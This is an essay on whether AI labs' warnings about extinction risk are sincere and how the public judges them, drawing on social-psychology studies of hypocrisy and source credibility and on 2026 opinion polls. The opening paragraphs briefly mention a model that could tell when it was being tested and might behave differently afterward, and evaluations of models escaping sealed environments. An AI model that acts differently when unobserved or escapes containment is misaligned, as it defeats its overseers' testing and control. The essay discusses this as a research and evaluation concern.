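Cryptographers could settle the lattice question in days, without a quantum computer, because they agree on what breaking a system means, know the key sizes, and can count the operations an attack needs. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether people will lose control of AI. Researchers disagree about what would count as losing control, the systems in question don't exist yet, and there is no formula for predicting a superintelligence's behaviour from that of today's models. A model that can tell when it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra sometimes could, may also behave differently once the test is over.

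Waiting doesn't help much either. Nobody would be left to compare forecasts after human extinction, and survival can be weak evidence against a warning. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and a listener finds them equally believable. Ten years without extinction should lower the listener's confidence that the first forecaster was the better guide only from 50% to about 48%.

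Evaluators can test parts of the forecast sooner by measuring how much AI speeds up a lab's research, how often models break out of sealed environments, and whether monitoring systems detect the escapes. A researcher like Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10%, could state in advance which results would make him halve or double that figure. Outsiders would still have to take his word for how those results bear on extinction, but they could see whether he revised his estimate when he had said he would.

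## How the public judges warnings from interested companies

Anyone who has to take Hubinger's word for what a test result means still has to judge the speaker. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with invented speakers and short texts, and pollsters have more recently started asking about AI companies. People reason about a speaker's motives roughly as they should under the signalling account, but they give some clues too much weight and others too little.

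### Speaking against one's interest

In a classic experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which could only hurt him. The lesson, according to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, is that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

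In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read a speech in which a politician took the environmental side in a dispute over industrial pollution. The speech was more persuasive when his background or his audience had given readers reason to expect him to take the other side.

The three researchers separated two suspicions listeners can have about a speaker. One is knowledge bias, where the speaker's background has given him a one-sided view of the facts. For example, a listener might think that lab staff have frightened one another by talking among themselves. The other is reporting bias, where the speaker knows better but tells people what suits him, as a listener might suspect if he thinks the warnings are advertisements. Only reporting bias is a doubt about sincerity. The publisher Lumen Learning cites the 1978 study to explain why audiences may discount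 a paid expert witness or a celebrity endorser.

These experiments match AI companies poorly in one respect. Their speakers rarely gained anything from seeming dangerous, whereas an AI company's warning can also advertise its product. Two people can therefore both follow the sensible rule of trusting speakers more when they argue against their own interest, yet reach opposite conclusions about an AI warning. One may think first of the regulation it could bring, and the other of the investors it could impress.

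### Suspected motives

A company can lose trust by not mentioning an obvious commercial interest. Bart Terwel and colleagues studied this in the Netherlands with carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and buries it. In 2009 they reported that people trusted environmental groups more than industrial companies, largely because people assumed the companies were serving their own interests. A company seemed less honest when its stated reasons didn't match the motives people assumed it had, for example when it talked only about the climate. In 2015 Gerdien de Vries, Terwel and others found that people were less likely to suspect an energy company of greenwashing if it gave a financial reason for a green investment than if it gave an environmental one.

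In a 2003 paper, Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found that consumers thought less of a company when it claimed to be acting only for the public but plainly benefited from its good works. They were much more forgiving if the company admitted that it benefited too. Forehand and Grier concluded that people object less to a company's self-interest than to feeling deceived.

Most Americans suspect AI companies of self-interest. CBS News (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, taken on 13–15 May, that listed possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they also wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks easier. The survey didn't ask about companies' motives for warning about AI. But a lab that presents its warnings as pure public service is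 addressing an audience that already doubts its motives. Judging by the Dutch findings, it would probably do better to admit that a reputation for caution also wins customers.

A lab's admission that its warnings help its business should make people only slightly more confident that it is sincere. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of sincere companies and 70% of insincere ones would admit this. A listener who starts out thinking a company is 50% likely to be sincere should raise that to only 53% after an admission, but lower it to 40% after a denial. Forehand and Grier's consumers behaved rather like this listener, since the admission mostly kept them from thinking less of the company.

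Audiences may be more generous when a company admits a weakness in its case, as in the old persuasion studies that Parmy Olson cited in The Straits Times. A 1999 review of this research by Daniel O'Keefe found that speakers who raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than speakers who ignored it. But outside advertising, speakers who raised an objection without answering it were slightly less persuasive than those who ignored it.

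When Anthropic warns of a danger and then describes its "strongest safeguards", it raises an objection and answers it, which O'Keefe found more persuasive than leaving the objection unanswered. Hubinger raised an objection without answering it when he said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If O'Keefe's result applies to these warnings, Hubinger's statement is the worse sales pitch and therefore better evidence that he meant it.

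### Words and deeds

The labs' most obvious handicap with the public is that they are building what they warn about. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns a vice seems to promise that he doesn't practise it, and participants found condemnation more convincing than a direct claim of good behaviour. In one online study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, people read about a character who illegally downloaded music. They thought less of the character for condemning illegal downloading than for falsely denying doing it.

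The fourth study tested reactions to "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but openly admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and never criticised anyone for it. The admission removed the whole penalty for hypocrisy, but participants still blamed them for the act.

Like honest hypocrites, who admit to doing what they call wrong, AI companies are open about building AI. But Amodei is defending an exception, since he says that building AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is right to do it, and people may punish that more. According to SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Huppert and colleagues found in 2023 that a person who says lying is sometimes acceptable can seem less moral than one who condemns all lying and then lies. If the same is true of warnings about AI, a lab leader who explained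 the race defence with every qualification it needs might lose more goodwill than one who just called for a slowdown and kept building AI.

Climate researchers face a similar complaint. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) ran two large online surveys in which people read about a researcher who advised the public to save energy, and learned how much energy the researcher used. A large carbon footprint badly damaged the researcher's credibility. It also made readers less willing to cut their own energy use, although the advice was the same. In a 2019 follow-up, the damage was much smaller if the researcher had once used a lot of energy but since cut down.

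The first reaction seems too strong as a judgement of sincerity. One person's flights add almost nothing to global warming, so a researcher who is terrified of it can still fly to a conference. A frontier AI lab can't so easily claim that its contribution is negligible, because by its own account its work is a large part of what brings dangerous AI closer. Its conduct is therefore stronger evidence of whether it is sincere than a researcher's flight is.

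The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) argued that people watch what speakers do because words are easy to fake. Anyone who learns mainly from others needs protection against people who say one thing and believe another, so learners look for what he calls credibility-enhancing displays, acts that would make little sense for someone who didn't hold the belief. If a man says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it, his companions can believe that he means it. Henrich's article is mainly a mathematical model of how beliefs spread, but it also draws on experiments in which children gave more to charity after watching an adult give than after hearing an adult recommend it.

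In a 2018 study of 58 Connecticut towns, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that volunteers promoting solar panels recruited about 63% more households if they had installed panels through the programme themselves. The volunteers chose whether to install, so the keenest may have been both more likely to install panels and better at recruiting. But in follow-up experiments, people thought an organiser believed more strongly in solar panels when they read that he had some himself.

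Henrich argues that people judge whether a speaker believes a claim partly by whether the speaker acts on it. Someone who warns that a mushroom is poisonous, for example, should refuse to eat it. An AI company that warns about its technology while continuing to sell it is acting against its own warning, and people who judge sincerity this way will be hard to convince with more essays. They should find an employee's resignation much easier to believe, because the person has visibly stopped doing the work. Delaying a training run could also count, but the public can't see the delay.

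### What the polls asked

Only one of the big polls of 2026 seems to have asked directly whether the warnings are sincere. Public First, a British research company, ran it online for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain on 13–15 September, just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports a sample of more than 2,000 people in each country and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the paraphrase in Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026), the poll asked whether employees of AI labs really believe that "AI will kill us all" or whether the warnings are a marketing strategy to draw attention to their products.

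In all six countries, more people called the warnings sincere than called them marketing. In France, 49.2% chose sincere and 25.4% chose marketing, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. The remaining quarter chose neither. People aged 25 to 34 were more suspicious, with 34.2% choosing marketing.

This is good evidence that only a minority held the "bullshit detector" position about staff that week, but it is much weaker evidence of how people viewed the companies. The question was about employees, who have less to gain from a warning than a chief executive does, and it was asked days after one of them had given up his job. People also had to choose between belief and marketing, even though a company can use a sincere employee's fear to sell its products.

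Some people also believed in the danger without believing that the speakers were sincere. In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so at least 13% of the French saw such a risk without calling the warnings sincere. Dima reports that people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to suspect that the warnings were marketing. Yet the same share of each group, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Trump called the extinction warnings a hoax on the second day of the survey, which may have affected what his supporters said about the people giving the warnings.

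Most other polls asked whether people trust the companies, and the answers were far worse. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked American adults how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said a lot and 21% said some, while 29% said not so much and 45% said none at all. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% must have both distrusted them and worried about the danger they warn of.

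People can distrust a company's leaders and still believe its warnings. Trusting leaders mostly means expecting them to behave well, and someone who thinks they are reckless has an extra reason to believe their product is dangerous. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, fits this reading. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. While 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Much of the public seems to have believed the warning without believing the reassurance that came with it.

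The warnings have not earned the leaders who issue them much personal trust either. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine industry leaders to handle AI responsibly. About 75% distrusted Amodei, and about 70% distrusted Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Amodei, the best known of the three for warning about AI, was distrusted at least as much as Huang, who wants the industry to keep going.

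I wouldn't read much into the five-point gap between them, because many respondents probably knew little about either man. In January, before the year's most publicised warnings, Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of the big technology companies, published a survey that asked about 1,800 Americans "What is your overall opinion of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman?" 26% were favourable, 30% were unfavourable, and 44% didn't know or had no opinion. The young people in the August poll may have been judging rich technology executives in general. That kind of distrust predates the current argument. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

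People seem readier to trust scientists. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI. When asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies, which came fourth (Future of Life Institute, 2025, full results). But the question was about who should decide, and a person can want scientists in charge without finding their warnings more honest than a company's.

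### Who gives the warning

Researchers can test whether the speaker matters by giving people the same text under different names. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had students read articles on subjects such as nuclear-powered submarines. Some students thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's view was about 23% with a trusted source and 7% with a distrusted one.

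Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study for AI, in which readers see the same extinction warning randomly attributed to an academic, a former lab employee or a chief executive. Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers would need about 1,600 people for each speaker to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 45%. They should also ask participants separately whether they think the speaker believes the warning and whether they think it is true, since most existing studies measure only how much opinions changed.

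The closest published attempt to compare warnings from different sources is a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). It randomly assigned each expert a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, or Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, or from a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Comparing Russell, an academic, with Aschenbrenner, a former employee, can't separate the effect of the author from that of the text, because their passages are so different. Russell's summarises the fears about alignment, while Aschenbrenner's tells a vivid story set in the near future.

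Focus groups offer limited evidence about how people respond to chief executives' warnings. Engagious, an American company that tests political messages, played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited the fears of Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the company replaced that argument with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard of. The new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified.

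It is reasonable to give an incident more weight than an executive's opinion, because an executive can say anything and a break-in has a victim who can confirm it. But a break-in is far from proof that AI could cause human extinction, and the groups seem to have moved quickly from one to the other. The test was also not very rigorous, because the August script included other changes, such as openly acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction, and Engagious did not quantify the improvement. By then, the news itself may also have made people more willing to listen.

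A speaker from outside the companies can change an audience's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, the audience had chosen to come, and no comparison group heard the same arguments from a lab executive. The result shows that newcomers are easier to persuade than experts, but not that the speaker's independence caused the change.

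Former employees have had the biggest audiences, though very unequal ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares three resignation posts. Coxon's got more than 100 million views, Jan Leike's in 2024 got 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million in two days. All three had quit, and Leike was by far the most senior, so neither resigning nor seniority explains the gap. Lichtenberg thinks the timing does, because Americans had turned against data centres during 2026 and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He adds that a belief can spread because people hear it repeatedly, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike.

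An audience's suspicion of a speaker may also wear off. Four weeks after Hovland and Weiss's students read the articles, the trusted sources were no longer more persuasive. The students still remembered the content but had stopped connecting it with *Pravda*. A 2004 review by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that this happens mainly when people learn who the source is after taking in the message. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone, and only later notices that the speaker sells AI, is therefore the most likely to stay afraid after their doubts about the speaker fade.

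### Inconsistency and candour

According to the signalling account, if most labs that feared AI would keep building it anyway, a listener who sees a lab keep building should barely lower their estimate of its sincerity. The hypocrisy experiments suggest that listeners will lower it much more. People treat a gap between words and deeds as a kind of lie, and seldom consider what an honest person in the same position would have done.

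Judging people's sincerity by whether they act on their words is reasonable in ordinary life. If a friend condemns illegal downloads but keeps downloading, that is some evidence that he doesn't mean it, because he could stop whenever he likes. *The function of hypocrisy norms*, a philosophical article, links blame for hypocrisy to society's need for moral talk that people can rely on. But an AI lab's failure to stop building AI is weaker evidence of insincerity, because stopping wouldn't end the danger it fears.

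People make the opposite mistake with candour and give it too much credit. A hypocrite who admits the inconsistency escapes the penalty for hypocrisy, but an insincere lab could say "we know how strange it is to build the thing we fear" as easily as a sincere one. The experiments that found this forgiveness also involved small offences, such as downloading music. A lab that is frank about risking other people's lives still exposes them to the same risk without their consent.

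Listeners could credit a company with sincerity only for admissions that don't also advertise the company, such as Anthropic's disclosure of how little of its research computing went to safety.
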